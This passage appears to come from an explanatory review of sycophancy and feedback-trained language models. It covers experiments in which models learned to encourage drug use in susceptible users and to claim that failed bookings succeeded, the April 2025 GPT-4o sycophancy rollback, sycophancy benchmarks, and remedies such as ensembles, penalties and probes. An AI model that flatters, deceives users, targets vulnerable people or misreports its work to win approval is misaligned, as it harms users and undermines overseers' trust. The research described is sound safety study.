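Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this with users simulated by language models. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and repeatedly trained it on feedback about its latest conversations. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and some gave a thumbs-up if it encouraged them. Even when only 2% of users did this, the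 model learned to encourage them while giving the rest suitable advice. It could recognise the susceptible users from descriptions of their character, and the result held even when those descriptions did not call them gullible.

In another setting, users asked a chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking system returned an error the users could not see. The chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded, because users disliked hearing about the error. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change after such training. For the therapy model that targeted 2% of users, the scores were no different from the original model's.

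The researchers decided how the simulated users would respond, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from susceptible users but not how common such users are. Carroll, who worked on this study, also co-wrote the criticism of Wen and colleagues. In that article, the critics accept that training on user feedback has led to misleading behaviour in real products.

### The GPT-4o update

The clearest public example is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or inclined to tell people what they wanted to hear. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

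The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong, but they can also favour agreeable responses. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, including changes to the model's memory of users, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not say how much each change had contributed. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes the company's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

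Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests had given good results, and a small group of users who tried the update had liked it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because the users had liked it. Its user trials count thumbs-up ratings and preferences between responses, so they measure much the same kind of approval that the update rewarded, and were unlikely to show where that approval was mistaken.

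On 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and let some users try updates early. It also said problems with a model's behaviour could in future block a release even if the user trials looked good.

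### Whether sycophancy has fallen

Companies report improvements on their own tests. *Anthropic reports 70-85% sycophancy reduction in latest models* (2026), a research note, cites company figures in which Anthropic's 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower for sycophancy than the earlier Opus 4.1. OpenAI reported a substantial improvement in GPT-5, according to the same note. Willison (2026) quotes a later Anthropic analysis of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

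An independent comparison, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), found no general decline. It tested 102 models from 17 companies, including the leading models of September 2026, on the same 60 messages. In each message, a user leaned towards one side of a decision, such as how to invest or whether to share money. On average, every model gave more arguments for the user's side than against it, and this bias has shown no significant trend since 2024. The companies' tests may cover more obvious flattery, which could have fallen while this milder bias remained.

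In an experiment with 1,500 people, Conlon and Schwardmann found that users do not always reward more sycophancy. Participants rated a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic as slightly less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one. The ordinary chatbot also favoured each participant's side, but it still brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings closer together than they were without a chatbot. The more sycophantic version had no significant effect of this kind.

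Raters' preferences are one cause of sycophancy. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises Sharma and colleagues' analysis of a large set of human comparisons, in which raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. Adding more raters would not correct this tendency, because raters share it.

But some sycophancy appears before training on preferences begins. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested several families of open models at successive stages of training. Sycophancy rose overall between the first and last stages in every family, but the tendency to validate users jumped when the models learned to imitate example responses, a stage that normally comes before training on preferences. Better raters would not remove sycophancy that a model has copied from its examples.

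Sycophancy can also make it harder to check a model by questioning it. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that asking "Are you sure?" changed 4–11% of answers, although the question gave the models no new information. A person who gets a different answer this way can't tell whether the model has found an error or is just giving in.

### Which remedies correct which mistakes

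Asking new questions during training corrects a reward model's errors about outputs unlike those that raters have already judged. Gao and colleagues calculated the possible benefit for training that covers a total distance d. If the developer divides it into k equal stages and trains a new reward model for each, the final quality rises by

β × d × log k

Using four stages instead of one therefore adds about 1.4 × β × d, and using 16 adds twice as much. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage, which the researchers did not test. There is some direct evidence from Pong that asking new questions during training helps. Christiano and colleagues' agent sometimes learned to rally endlessly when people answered questions only at the start. But new questions do not correct the raters' own mistakes. When Williams and colleagues collected new feedback in every round, the harmful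 behaviour still became more extreme as training continued.

A penalty for moving away from the starting model limits how far training can exploit a mistake, but does not correct it. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect on true quality as stopping early. At any given distance from the starting model, quality was no higher with the penalty than without it, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings. The developer still needs another measure of quality to decide when to stop training.

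An ensemble averages the scores of several reward models, which reduces the errors that differ between them. In the example of 100 outputs, averaging four reward models with independent errors would raise the winner's true quality from 1.8 to 2.2 units above average. If the errors of any two models had a correlation of 0.5, the winner's quality would rise only to 2.0. Reward models trained on the same comparisons also learn the same human mistakes, which averaging does not remove. Christiano and colleagues and Asghari and colleagues both used ensembles, but neither team measured how much an ensemble delays the fall in quality.

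Better tools and more information help when raters make mistakes because they cannot see what they need to. The white lines in the robot's scene are one example. The corrected story experiment by Chandna and colleagues is another, although it gave the missing information to a reward model rather than to people. Accuracy stayed close to chance with the newer language model but without the full stories, and reached 72% only when both the language model and the reward model received the full text.

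Extra effort alone may not prevent raters' mistakes. Wen and colleagues' programmers spent slightly longer on each program from the trained model than on each one from the original (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests, but still made more mistakes. More time might help with the questions about stories, where people used all three minutes they were given. Groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the correct answers to those questions.

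AI assistance can help raters catch errors that they would recognise once someone pointed them out. A model can criticise an answer, write tests for a program, divide a task into parts that are easier to check, or debate the answer with another model. Wen and colleagues note that most studies of these methods have not tested them on subtle, misleading errors. Success on planted errors may not carry over to these. In earlier research, a probe, which checks a model's internal activity for signs of deception, almost perfectly detected flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. A similar probe did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' model.

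Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harmful behaviour, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to talk users out of travelling, for example by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter didn't remove these conversations, so training continued to reward them.
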